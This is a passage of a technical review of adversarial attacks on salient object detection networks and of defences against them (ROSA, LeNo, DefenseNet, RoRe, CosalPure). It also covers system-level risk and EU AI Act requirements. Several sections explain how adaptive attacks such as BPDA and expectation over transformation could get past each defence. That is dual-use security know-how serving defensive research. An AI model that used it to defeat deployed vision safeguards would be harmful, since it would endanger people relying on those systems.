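Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the pattern more effective and less natural, as predicted. Beyond 0.5, AP rises again, so the pattern becomes less effective and less natural. A looser limit allows every pattern that a tighter one does, so the weaker results probably mean the optimisation failed to find the best pattern. The test used only one description, so its results are hard to generalise.

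Constraints on appearance can help an attack. RAUCA penalises sharp differences between neighbouring points to make the pattern look smoother. Removing this penalty made the pattern less effective, raising the mean AP in simulation from 0.082 to 0.160. Smooth patterns may be less affected by changes in distance and angle than fine detail is.

"Natural" also has different meanings in these studies. Lyu and colleagues asked how natural a car looked. In their main survey, Fang and colleagues asked which of three repainted vehicles best matched a reference, either the surroundings or an object typical of the scene. People chose the vehicle painted with Fang and colleagues' method 53.1% of the time when the reference was the surroundings and 85.3% when it was an object. Neither question measures whether someone who came across the vehicle would notice it or find it suspicious.

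A pattern that matches a vehicle to its surroundings may also hide it from people, as texture borrowed from the background may. To show that the pattern is adversarial camouflage, researchers would have to test how easily people can still see the vehicle.

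## Tests of defences

Researchers have tested several defences for SOD and CoSOD networks against altered image files, but none against patterns painted on objects. Some defences recover most of the accuracy that an attack removes, but nearly all the tests used attacks that were not designed to overcome the defence. An adaptive attack, which targets the model and its defence together, could reduce accuracy much more.

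### ROSA: shuffling pixels and repairing the map

Li and colleagues published a defence along with their attack on SOD networks, and both go by the name ROSA. The defence relies on the idea that adversarial noise is a delicate pattern, while networks tolerate other kinds of noise fairly well. ROSA therefore scrambles the image slightly before the network processes it:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour. The program starts with a regular grid of centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, and moves each centre to the mean of its pixels. It repeats this until the centres settle.
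2. Shuffle the pixels at random within each superpixel.
3. Run an ordinary SOD network, the backbone, on the shuffled image to get a rough saliency map.
4. Repair the map with a graph model that compares all pairs of pixels.

Shuffling keeps the altered pixel values in the image but breaks up their arrangement. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have the value 120, and an attack changes them to 136, 104, 136 and 104. A filter with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives 0 before the attack and 64 after it. If the four pixels are then shuffled, four of the six possible arrangements give 0, one gives 64 and one gives −64.

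Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so shuffling the pixels within each one preserves those outlines. Replacing each superpixel with its average colour would also destroy the noise pattern, but Li and colleagues prefer shuffling because it makes whole objects harder to recognise, which pushes the network to learn from contrast between regions. They suspect that SOD networks otherwise learn to detect the kinds of object common in their training images.

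The graph model, a conditional random field, looks for the map y* with the lowest energy:

E(y*) = Σ Eᵤ(y*ᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ Eₚ(y*ᵢ, y*ⱼ)

The first sum, over pixels, keeps the result close to the rough map y. The second, over pairs of pixels, penalises different labels for similar pixels. Its strength for a given pair depends on

ω₁ · exp(−d² / (2 · 160²) − c² / (2 · 3²)) + ω₂ · exp(−d² / (2 · 3²))

where d is the distance between the pixels, c is their difference in colour, and ω₁ and ω₂ are learned weights. For two pixels 40 apart with a colour difference of 3, the first exponential is 0.59. With a colour difference of 12, it is only 0.0003. The first term therefore links distant pixels if their colours nearly match, and the second links close neighbours of any colour. The colours come from a smoothed copy of the input.

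ROSA trains the backbone and the graph model together on shuffled versions of unaltered images. The table shows F-measures on HKU-IS with DSS as the backbone and a perturbation bound of 25.

| Defence | Attacked images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74% | 87.50% |
| JPEG compression | 12.61% | 87.28% |
| Reducing colours to 3 bits | 31.80% | 87.07% |
| Smoothing filter | 54.93% | 85.92% |
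| Total-variation smoothing | 77.44% | 84.39% |
| ROSA | 83.18% | 88.48% |

Total-variation smoothing, which reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, comes within 6 points of ROSA on the attacked images and doesn't require retraining the network. On three other datasets, ROSA leads it by 2 to 6 points.

Another experiment tested the parts of ROSA separately, using networks trained only on MSRA-B. Shuffling raised the F-measure of DSS on attacked images from 51.08% to 79.09%, but lowered it on unaltered images from 87.13% to 82.89%. Adding the graph model raised the scores to 82.18% on attacked images and 85.78% on unaltered ones. The graph model alone reached only 53.86% on attacked images. Shuffling therefore provides nearly all the protection, and the graph model mainly recovers accuracy lost through shuffling.

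### LeNo: learned noise inside the network

ROSA's extra steps take time, and its noise does not depend on what the network has learned. LeNo, by Wang, Wan and Tang, instead adds noise to the network's early features and learns how strong that noise should be.

LeNo draws two arrays of random numbers from a normal distribution and multiplies each number by a learned weight that starts at 0.25. One array covers a vertical band half as wide as the feature map, and the other covers a horizontal band half as high, so together they form a cross. The central quarter of the map receives both sets of noise, and the corners, which make up another quarter, receive none. LeNo uses this shape because salient objects tend to appear near the centre of a picture.

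LeNo uses one channel of the network's final stage to estimate the average of the noisy features, which should help the network correct for the noise when it produces the saliency map.

Training uses only unaltered images and has two phases. The first alternates between updating the network and updating the noise weights. The second freezes the noise weights and the layers before them, then trains the remaining layers to predict both the saliency map and the noisy features.

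Wang, Wan and Tang compared LeNo with ROSA and with L2P, a method from image classification that also adds learned noise to features. The table gives F-measures for GateNet under PGD with a bound of 20.

| Defence | HKU-IS, unaltered | HKU-IS, PGD | DUTS, unaltered | DUTS, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 0.313 | 0.892 | 0.208 |
| ROSA | 0.928 | 0.554 | 0.859 | 0.376 |
| L2P | 0.824 | 0.652 | 0.706 | 0.493 |
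| LeNo | 0.928 | 0.654 | 0.861 | 0.502 |

LeNo is about as accurate as ROSA on unaltered images and about as accurate as L2P on attacked ones. Under attack, GateNet with LeNo is still well below its normal accuracy. On DUTS, LeNo recovers 43% of the F-measure lost to the PGD attack.

LeNo's clearest advantage is speed. Across seven networks, it adds at most 0.5 milliseconds per image, while ROSA adds between 271 and 1,022. GateNet, for example, takes 40.5 milliseconds per image without a defence. LeNo adds 0.2 milliseconds and ROSA adds 1,022, so GateNet could process about 25 images a second with LeNo but only one with ROSA.

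The defence also helped BBSNet, which uses a depth map as well as a colour image. On NJU2K, its F-measure rose from 0.340 to 0.753 under attack, but it fell from 0.907 to 0.887 on unaltered images. All of the protection came from the noise, since adding the noise estimate slightly improved results on unaltered images and slightly worsened them on attacked images.

A defence can lower a model's score if the attack is weak. Images from the ROSA attack on GateNet barely affect PiCANet, which scores 0.917 on the altered HKU-IS images. It scores 0.903 with the ROSA defence and 0.913 with LeNo.

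### DefenseNet: removing an adversarial cloud

Sun and colleagues designed DefenseNet to protect satellite-image detectors from their cloud attack, AdvCloud. It is a separate network that turns a cloudy image into an estimate of the clear one, so operators can add it without retraining their detectors.

In training, AdvCloud first alters a clear image I to mislead DAFNet, the detector. A second version adds random noise to the cloud and exposure maps, to prepare DefenseNet for attacks that it has not met. DefenseNet then restores both images, giving I′ and I′ᵍ, and training minimises

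L = |I′ − I| + |I′ᵍ − I| + 0.1 · |I′ − I′ᵍ|

The first two terms compare each restored image with the clear original, and the third makes the two restorations agree.

The next table gives DAFNet's F-measures on cloudy images from EORSSD. Sun and colleagues also built a version of DefenseNet on FFA-Net, a network for removing haze. VMI-FGSM is a refinement of MI-FGSM.

| Images | No defence | JPEG compression | DefenseNet | FFA-Net version |
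|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated cloud | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| AdvCloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| FGSM | 0.288 | 0.508 | 0.647 | 0.700 |
| PGD | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.129 | 0.341 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

DefenseNet does best against AdvCloud, the attack in its training data, and much worse against VMI-FGSM. The noisy training images help it against other attacks, raising its score under PGD from 0.526 to 0.724.

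Oddly, DefenseNet scores higher on AdvCloud images than on images with ordinary cloud. One reason may be that its training images contained no ordinary cloud. Another may be that AdvCloud uses the correct mask to compute its changes, so the changes could carry traces of the mask that DefenseNet might learn to exploit. In that case, part of the 0.823 score would be an artefact of the test.

Some of DefenseNet's improvement also comes from removing cloud rather than undoing the attack. Without the defence, U²-Net scores 0.617 under ordinary cloud and 0.550 on AdvCloud images computed on DAFNet. With DefenseNet, it scores 0.764 on the AdvCloud images, well above its undefended score under ordinary cloud.

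### Denoising and brightening against Jadena

Jadena combines noise with changes in exposure, so a defence that removes only noise may leave part of the attack in place. Its developers tested their images against HGD, a network that removes adversarial noise. HGD is trained to make a classifier's high-level features for the cleaned image match those for the original.

On Cosal2015, HGD reduced Jadena's success rate from 51.5% to 48.9% against GCAGC and from 60.1% to 52.7% against PoolNet. The rate against GICD rose from 68.9% to 69.8%.

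The exposure changes cannot be the only reason for these weak results. I-FGSM changes only noise, yet HGD lowered its success rate against GICD only from 72.9% to 70.1%. HGD may not suit CoSOD images, since it was designed for classifiers. It also slightly raised GICD's failure rate on images with random noise, from 23.7% to 27.1%.

Correcting the exposure with ZeroDCE, a network that brightens dark images, raised Jadena's success rate against GICD to 79.2%. Brightening can amplify the noise along with the picture. If it multiplies pixel values by 1.5, for example, a change of 16 levels becomes 24.

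### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images in many small steps. Purification uses it to rebuild an input image without the adversarial change. DiffPure, a defence for image classifiers, adds enough random noise to obscure the adversarial change, then runs the model to remove both.

The balance between image and noise after the first stage is

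z_T = √ᾱ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where z₀ is the original, ε is random noise and ᾱ falls as the number of noise steps T grows. If ᾱ is 0.64, the result contains 0.8 times the original and 0.6 times the noise. An adversarial change of 0.1 shrinks to 0.08 and sits among random changes with a typical size of 0.6. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, while too much destroys details that the model then has to invent.

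RoRe, a purification defence for SOD published in 2023, tries to avoid damaging unaltered images:

1. Add noise for 15 or 25 steps, depending on the detector, and remove it with a diffusion model.
2. Run the detector on both the original and the purified image.
3. Decide whether the original was attacked. A classifier votes on several noisy copies of the image, and a second check compares the two saliency maps.
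4. If neither check finds an attack, return the map for the original. Otherwise, use a small network to refine the map for the purified image.

The tests of RoRe used PGD attacks computed on each detector with a bound of 20. The defence raised the F-measure by about 60 percentage points for GateNet, 40 for PFSNet and 48 for PiCANet. On unaltered images, GateNet lost only about 0.2 points, because RoRe usually returned the original map. RoRe's repeated denoising makes it slow.

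### CosalPure: using the rest of the group

DiffPure processes an image without information about its content. Zhu and colleagues argue that it can therefore add false details that mislead a CoSOD network, and that it handles adversarial exposure poorly. A real photograph can plausibly contain an unusually dark region, so a diffusion model is unlikely to change it.

Their defence, CosalPure, first learns what the images in the group have in common. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which takes a written description as a guide when it removes noise. The description is "a photo of S*", where S* is an invented word. CosalPure looks for the vector c that represents S* best:

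c = the value of c* that minimises the average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c*) − ε‖²

Here z_t is a compressed version of an image with random noise ε added at step t, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of that noise. A description that fits the image helps the model separate the image from the noise. The average covers all the images in the group, and only c* changes during the search.

The unaltered images help because one vector has to fit the whole group. In a group of dog pictures, a vector that represents a dog lowers the error for every image. Adversarial changes vary from image to image, so a vector that represents the changes in one image would do little to lower the error for the others. The unaltered images also show what the object looks like without an attack.

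CosalPure then purifies every image in the group, since it does not know which ones someone has altered:

1. A network called the continuous representation module enlarges the image and removes some of the noise.
2. The program compresses the image and adds random noise for 250 steps.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise, with c as its guide.
4. The CoSOD network processes the rebuilt group.

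Zhu and colleagues altered half of the images in each group with Jadena. The detection rate in the table is the share of all images, altered and unaltered, with an IoU above 0.5. They call it the "success rate" because it counts successful detections.

| Dataset | Detector | No defence | DiffPure | CosalPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosal2015 | GICD | 34.9% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Cosal2015 | GCAGC | 52.9% | 49.9% | 59.8% |
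| Cosal2015 | PoolNet | 56.8% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| iCoseg | GICD | 40.1% | 44.5% | 54.0% |
| iCoseg | GCAGC | 64.7% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| iCoseg | PoolNet | 58.5% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| CoSOD3k | GICD | 32.8% | 38.9% | 46.6% |
| CoSOD3k | GCAGC | 44.5% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| CoSOD3k | PoolNet | 44.7% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| CoCA | GICD | 18.4% | 17.1% | 24.1% |
| CoCA | GCAGC | 23.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| CoCA | PoolNet | 22.4% | 21.9% | 26.3% |

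CosalPure beats DiffPure in all twelve rows, by between 4 and 10 points. In four rows, DiffPure is worse than no defence at all.

CosalPure's gains on Cosal2015 come entirely from the altered half of the images, where it raises GICD's detection rate from 10.5% to 54.2%. On the unaltered half, it lowers the rate from 58.8% to 57.9% for GICD, from 76.4% to 72.4% for PoolNet and from 68.0% to 59.7% for GCAGC. The losses outweigh the gains in GCAGC's average precision, which falls from 0.785 to 0.745 over the whole dataset.

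The learned vector seems to contribute less than the name "concept learning" suggests. Zhu and colleagues tested CosalPure without parts of the process, with these detection rates on Cosal2015:

| Version | GICD | GCAGC | PoolNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Continuous representation module only | 51.9% | 55.3% | 68.4% |
| Full process with the word "None" as its guide | 52.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
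| Full process with the learned vector | 56.0% | 59.8% | 69.1% |

For GICD, the continuous representation module alone provides 17 of the 21 points. Zhu and colleagues trained the module on 50,000 ImageNet pictures altered with PGD noise of up to 16 levels, the same bound as Jadena's noise. It also beat DiffPure with all three detectors on both datasets where they tested it alone. CosalPure's lead over DiffPure therefore comes largely from this module, a conventional denoiser that DiffPure lacks.

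A test with motion blur gives better evidence for the learned vector, because CosalPure ran without the module. When half the images in each Cosal2015 group were blurred, CosalPure raised the detection rate from 39.2% to 45.8%, while DiffPure lowered it to 31.5%.

### How blocked gradients can make a model look robust

If a defence g processes the image before the detector, the gradient that an attack such as PGD needs becomes

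∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂g(x) · ∂g(x)/∂x

The second factor may be zero, or the attacker's software may be unable to compute it. PGD then gets no useful direction, even when a harmful change exists.

Reducing colours to 3 bits, one of the defences in the ROSA comparison, is a simple example of how PGD can miss a change that gets past a defence. Suppose the program rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 32. Values of 119, 120 and 121 all become 96, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the defended model scores the same as it does without an attack. But raising the value from 120 to 136 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so the defence doubles a change of 16 levels to 32.

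Attackers have two standard ways around this problem:

- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real defence on the image but replaces it with a simple function when computing the gradient. Rounding roughly preserves pixel values, so the attacker can treat its output as equal to its input and use a derivative of 1.
- **Expectation over transformation**, the averaging method used for physical camouflage, also works for random defences. The attacker runs the defence several times and averages the gradients, which removes much of the randomness.

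Li and colleagues write that ROSA's shuffling "does not support backward propagating gradients" to the image because it has no learnable parameters, but a step without parameters can still pass a gradient to its input. Shuffling only moves pixel values, so if a pixel moves from position A to position B, the gradient at B belongs to the pixel that came from A. An attacker could hold the superpixels fixed, shuffle the image, compute the gradient through the backbone and the graph model, and return each gradient entry to its pixel's original position.

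Averaging over many shuffles would give every pixel in a superpixel almost the same gradient, because each is equally likely to land in any position. The attack would then brighten or darken whole superpixels. In the earlier example, it might raise all four sky pixels to 136, and shuffling them would not undo the change.

ROSA could still make such an attack harder. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, but if it is divided into 300 superpixels, the attacker can usefully choose only about 900. An experiment would have to show whether this is enough to protect the object.

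### Which trials used an adaptive attack

Only RoRe's trial included an attack on the defence itself, and that attack covered only part of it.

| Defence | Model used to compute the attack | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| ROSA | A separate DSS, or ROSA's own DSS backbone | No |
| LeNo | GateNet or BBSNet, apparently without the defence | No |
| DefenseNet | DAFNet without DefenseNet | No |
| HGD | ResNet50 for Jadena, GICD for the noise attacks | No |
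| CosalPure | ResNet50 for Jadena | No |
| RoRe | The detector and the purifier | Partly |

**ROSA.** The score of 83.18% comes from an attack on ROSA's own backbone, which is a harder test than an attack on a separate DSS, but the attack left out the shuffling and the graph model. Li and colleagues also varied the bound from 0 to 30 on 500 images. ROSA's score dropped slightly and then levelled off, which they take as evidence of robustness. The result could equally mean that the attack, which they computed on an undefended DSS, did not find changes that harm ROSA. An attack on the complete system would normally do more damage as the bound grows.

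ROSA's apparent robustness also depends heavily on the attack. When Wang, Wan and Tang added ROSA to GateNet, the F-measure on HKU-IS was 0.921 under the ROSA attack and 0.554 under PGD. Neither attack took the defence into account, so even the lower figure may overstate ROSA's robustness.

Wang, Wan and Tang tested LeNo on images attacked using the original GateNet. LeNo retrains the network, so the attack has to transfer to new weights, and some of the apparent protection may come just from that. PFSNet and PiCANet, which have no defence but were not used to compute the attack, score 0.694 and 0.808 on the same HKU-IS images, compared with 0.654 for GateNet with LeNo. Retraining GateNet without LeNo's noise and testing it on these images would show how much the noise contributes.

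An adaptive attack on LeNo should be fairly simple, because the noise is an ordinary part of the network and gradients pass through it. If the network draws new noise for each image, the attacker can average over several draws.

Sun and colleagues call their test with AdvCloud a white-box defence because they trained DefenseNet on that attack. AdvCloud uses only DAFNet's gradients, so the attack does not account for DefenseNet. DefenseNet is a standard convolutional network, so an attacker with its weights could run PGD on DefenseNet and DAFNet as a single model.

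**CosalPure.** An attack on the whole process would take a lot of computation, since it has to pass gradients through 250 denoising steps and through the search for the vector c. The attacker could instead alter several images so that c represents the wrong object. Zhu and colleagues show that c still represents the right object when Jadena alters two images out of five, but Jadena does not try to change c. They also left half of every test group unaltered. Altering every image would remove the clean examples that the method relies on.

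RoRe's developers attacked it with BPDA combined with expectation over transformation, using ten attack steps and averaging 15 runs at each step. The F-measure fell by at most 14 percentage points. This is the best evidence that a defence for SOD can withstand an attacker who knows about it. However, the perturbation bound was 10, half the bound in the ordinary PGD test, and the attack did not account for the two checks that decide which saliency map to return. If an attacker fooled both checks, RoRe would return the map for the unpurified image.

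### Training on attacks and proving a limit

Adversarial training avoids the problem of a separate defence that an attacker can bypass. It trains the detector itself on attacked images:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where no entry of δ is larger than ε

At each training step, an attack searches for the change δ that most harms the current network, and the network learns to give the correct map anyway. The attack has full access to the network throughout, so blocked gradients are less likely to hide a weakness. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each update with a ten-step PGD attack takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

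None of the SOD and CoSOD defences above trains the detector this way. Li and colleagues left attacked images out of ROSA's training data because they wanted it to work against different kinds of attack. DefenseNet does train on attacked images, but it leaves the detector unchanged, and the attack does not adapt as DefenseNet learns.

None of these defences provides a certified bound, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can push the result past a stated limit. For SOD, such a proof might guarantee that at least 80% of an object's pixels stay marked for any change of up to 2 levels. Without one, the defences' scores apply only to the attacks tested.

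## From a wrong saliency map to a system failure

A wrong saliency map does harm only if a larger system relies on it. Researchers have published much less evidence about such systems than about the maps.

### Where systems use saliency models

Surveys of the field list many applications. Wang and colleagues include image captioning, object discovery by robots, and person re-identification (matching the same person across different cameras). *Salient Object Detection* (2014), an older survey, adds compression, visual tracking and browsing image collections. Person re-identification is the closest either list comes to surveillance, and neither includes medical imaging. The lists show that researchers have tried saliency models in these tasks, but not that anyone routinely depends on them.

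Remote sensing software uses saliency to pick out regions of interest in satellite and aerial images. *Review of Visual Saliency Detection with Comprehensive Information* (2018) lists object detection and land cover classification among the tasks that have used this step. It also notes that methods made for ordinary photographs often do poorly on these images, partly because the targets are small.

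Saliency detection has more varied uses in robotics. *Attention-based Active Visual Search for Mobile Robots* (2018) cites work on 3D mapping, fast navigation through clutter, and grasping. These works date from 2005 to 2015, so few if any use the deep networks that the attacks target.

Two papers tested saliency models on real robots:

- *Hierarchical Salient Object Detection for Assisted Grasping* (2017) used saliency to separate unknown objects from their background, so that a mobile robot of the kind used in bomb disposal could pick them up and put them down. In one trial the motion planner got stuck and the operator had to move a joint by a few degrees. In another, the gripper knocked over a box. Both problems arose in planning or movement, after the saliency stage.
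- *Learning Spatially Adaptive Structural Coordination for Underwater Salient Object Detection* (2026) ran a SOD network on the onboard computer of an underwater robot in a water tank. The network produced 21 maps a second while the robot observed objects at close range. The paper suggests that the maps could later guide inspection or keep the camera on an object.

Both were trials without an attacker. Companies don't have to publish which models their products contain, so research papers can't show how common saliency models are in commercial use.

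Whether a missed object causes a delay or a failure also depends on how the system uses the saliency map. Suppose a robot is looking for a mug in a room divided into 20 regions and needs 3 seconds to inspect each one, starting with the most salient. If the mug is in the most salient region, the robot finds it in 3 seconds. If an attack moves that region to the bottom of the ranking, the search takes a minute. But if the robot inspects only the five most salient regions, the attack prevents it from finding the mug at all.

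### Four conditions for a harmful miss

Li and colleagues warn that corrupt images at the saliency stage "could be a catastrophe to the entire system". They offer this as a reason for their work and do not test it. For an attack to cause such a failure by hiding an object, four things have to happen:

1. The attacker alters the input.
2. The saliency stage misses the object.
3. No other sensor, model or later frame recovers it.
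4. The system acts as if the object were not there.

The probability of a failure is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the attacker always gets access, the attack hides the object 60% of the time, the rest of the system fails to recover it in 20% of those cases, and the system acts on half of the remaining misses. The attack then causes a failure 6% of the time (1 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). The success rate in an attack study estimates at most the second of these probabilities, so it is not the failure rate of a system.

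Most of the studies assume that the attacker has access. For example, Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who alters satellite images during transmission, but they do not test whether anyone could do this.

Researchers have thoroughly tested whether altered image files make a saliency model miss an object, though often with scores that do not separate a missing object from an untidy mask. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, distinguish attacks that make objects vanish from attacks that make a detector report objects that do not exist. The same distinction would help in saliency research. If a robot's saliency map covers the object and half the background, the map still shows that something is there, although the robot may reach for the wrong place.

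The main test of whether another sensor can rescue a SOD network is the attack on BBSNet described earlier, where an untouched depth map did not prevent a large loss of accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that combining several kinds of input does not necessarily protect a model when an attacker alters only one. Researchers have also built attacks that alter several inputs at once. Nor can a system easily flag an altered image, because detecting adversarial examples is in general as hard as classifying them correctly.

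None of the saliency studies discussed here measured what a system did after a miss. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases involving other models, in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. Those cases show that a small change to an image can lead to a dangerous action, but not how a robot with a separate saliency stage would behave.

### Errors that last from frame to frame

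A camera usually gives a system many chances to detect an object. Suppose an attack hides the object in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the object in ten frames in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so at 21 frames a second the system would almost certainly find it within half a second. But if the attack either works or fails on the whole sequence, the chance of ten misses is 50%.

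Research on visual trackers suggests that errors in successive frames can be far from independent. A tracker starts with a picture of its target, called the template, and looks for the target in each new frame, typically near its last known position. Early attacks had to compute a new change for every frame. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, instead computed a single change from the template and added it to every later frame. On standard benchmarks, this misled trackers more effectively than earlier attacks did. They could also steer a tracker along a chosen path by preparing several changes in advance, each for a different direction.

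*Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) describes an attack that exploits background objects resembling the target. The attack uses a text description to find similar regions in several frames, then uses saliency information about the foreground and background to weaken the features the tracker uses to tell them apart. The tracker's confidence gradually falls, and it drifts away from its target. The paper reports that the attack works against several types of tracker.

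The attack in that study uses saliency to mislead a tracker, so the study does not show that a wrong saliency map makes a tracker fail. It does show how an error can grow over time, since a tracker that has drifted may search the wrong part of the next frame. A SOD network that processes each frame separately does not carry errors forward, so it should find the object again as soon as the attack stops working. But a system that uses the network's maps to aim a camera could still turn the camera away from the object and lose it.

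A direct test would be to run a SOD network on attacked video, pass its saliency maps to a tracker or robot, and count how many frames that system takes to recover the object.

### A file, a camera feed or an object

An attacker can alter the input at three main points, and different attacks suit each one.

| Point of access | Attacks that fit | Tests on SOD or CoSOD networks |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Jadena; noise computed on a surrogate; white-box noise if the network's weights are public | Many |
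| Camera feed | AdvCloud; noise prepared in advance for many frames | AdvCloud on still images only |
| Object itself | Printed or painted patterns; altered textures | None in the studies discussed here |

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel, has plenty of time and can check the result before sending it. Most SOD and CoSOD attacks fit this setting, including the use of Jadena for privacy, where the user wants the detector to miss the object.

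To alter a **camera feed**, the attacker must intercept the images before they reach the program. Live video leaves far less time for this than a stored satellite image does. The underwater robot's computer produces one map about every 48 milliseconds. Ten-step PGD needs at least ten forward and ten backward passes through a network for each frame, so an attacker would need much faster hardware. A change prepared in advance, like the one by Nakka and Salzmann, avoids this problem. The nearest equivalent among the segmentation attacks described earlier is the single pattern that misleads SAM 2 on many images.

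An attacker who controls the feed could hide an object from almost any detector by replaying footage from before it arrived, and so may not need adversarial noise. The noise is more useful when the feed has to stay current and look normal, for instance because a guard is also watching it.

Changing the **object itself** requires no access to the computer system. The printed vehicle patterns are one example, though most had less effect on model cars than in simulation. In *STA*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) computed an altered texture for a 3D object that made trackers less accurate and sometimes made them drift off the object completely. This test is closer to a system that runs over time than tests on separate photographs are, but it does not involve a SOD network.

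The wider literature has the same gap. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 60 physical attacks, none of which targets a saliency model. The attacks use patches, clothing, stickers and projected light, and in a few cases the camera or sound. Their targets include image classifiers, a steering model, and detectors of people, vehicles and traffic signs.

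### The record of real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues describe several cases in which people evaded machine learning systems outside the laboratory:

- In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits.
- In a case from 2022, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.
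- Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and no optimisation.

None of these cases involves a saliency model. The NIST report is a taxonomy of attacks and covers only prominent examples, so the absence of saliency models is not evidence that they are safe. A failure might also be hard to trace to the saliency stage. If a robot ignores an object, its owner may record a navigation fault without looking at the saliency map. And if few important systems use these models, attackers have had little reason to target them.

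The phishing case also suggests that a realistic test should include crude changes such as cropping and blurring, because someone who can hide an object this way doesn't need to compute a gradient.

### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses adversarial inputs, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Whether it covers a saliency model therefore depends on the system that uses the model. It might cover a network that helps a regulated machine avoid people, but is unlikely to cover a program that crops holiday pictures.

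The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text, which contains three relevant requirements:

- Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from its environment. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this.
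- The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte et al. distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns data that differ from the training data. Ordinary fog seems to fall under the second requirement in the list and a computed cloud under the third, so performing well in bad weather would not be enough to show compliance.

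Article 15 sets no perturbation bound, standard attack or maximum failure rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provisions and hope to inform the technical standards that should fill in the details.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

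NIST's voluntary guidance, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, adversarial camouflage is an evasion attack, which changes a trained model's input to make its output wrong. The attack by Borji and colleagues, which needed only the front part of a network, fits the "gray-box" category for partial knowledge. The guidance doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because this depends on the application.

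### What a test report should state

Differences in method make attack studies hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues point to differences in the detectors, datasets, metrics and attack settings, and Vassilev and colleagues blame a lack of reliable benchmarks. A useful report on a saliency model would therefore need to state:

- what the attacker can alter (a file, a feed or an object) and what they know about the model and its defences;
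- the limit on the change, with a separate measure of visibility for effects such as exposure;
- the result of an adaptive attack, if the system has a defence;
- the failure rate on the same images without an attack;
- how often the object disappears from the map, and at what threshold, as well as the usual overall scores;
- which models the researchers tested, including recent ones, and whether they match the version in use;
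- the results of a physical trial, if an attacker could reach the object, with the distances, angles, lighting and number of photographs;
- whether another sensor or a later frame recovered the object, and what the system then did.

The exact version of a network matters because developers often store its weights at lower precision to run it on a small device. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this can make a model more vulnerable. A test on the full-precision network may therefore overstate the robustness of the version running on a robot.

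Physical trials are rare partly because they are "exceptionally costly", as Nguyen and colleagues put it. Simulation is cheaper, but they note that one study of simulated stickers on road signs did not check how closely its images matched real ones.

A report should also give the number of cases tested. If a network misses no objects in 300 randomly chosen frames, its true miss rate could still be 1%, because a network with that rate would also miss none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 21 frames a second, a 1% rate means a miss about every five seconds on average. The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the sample.
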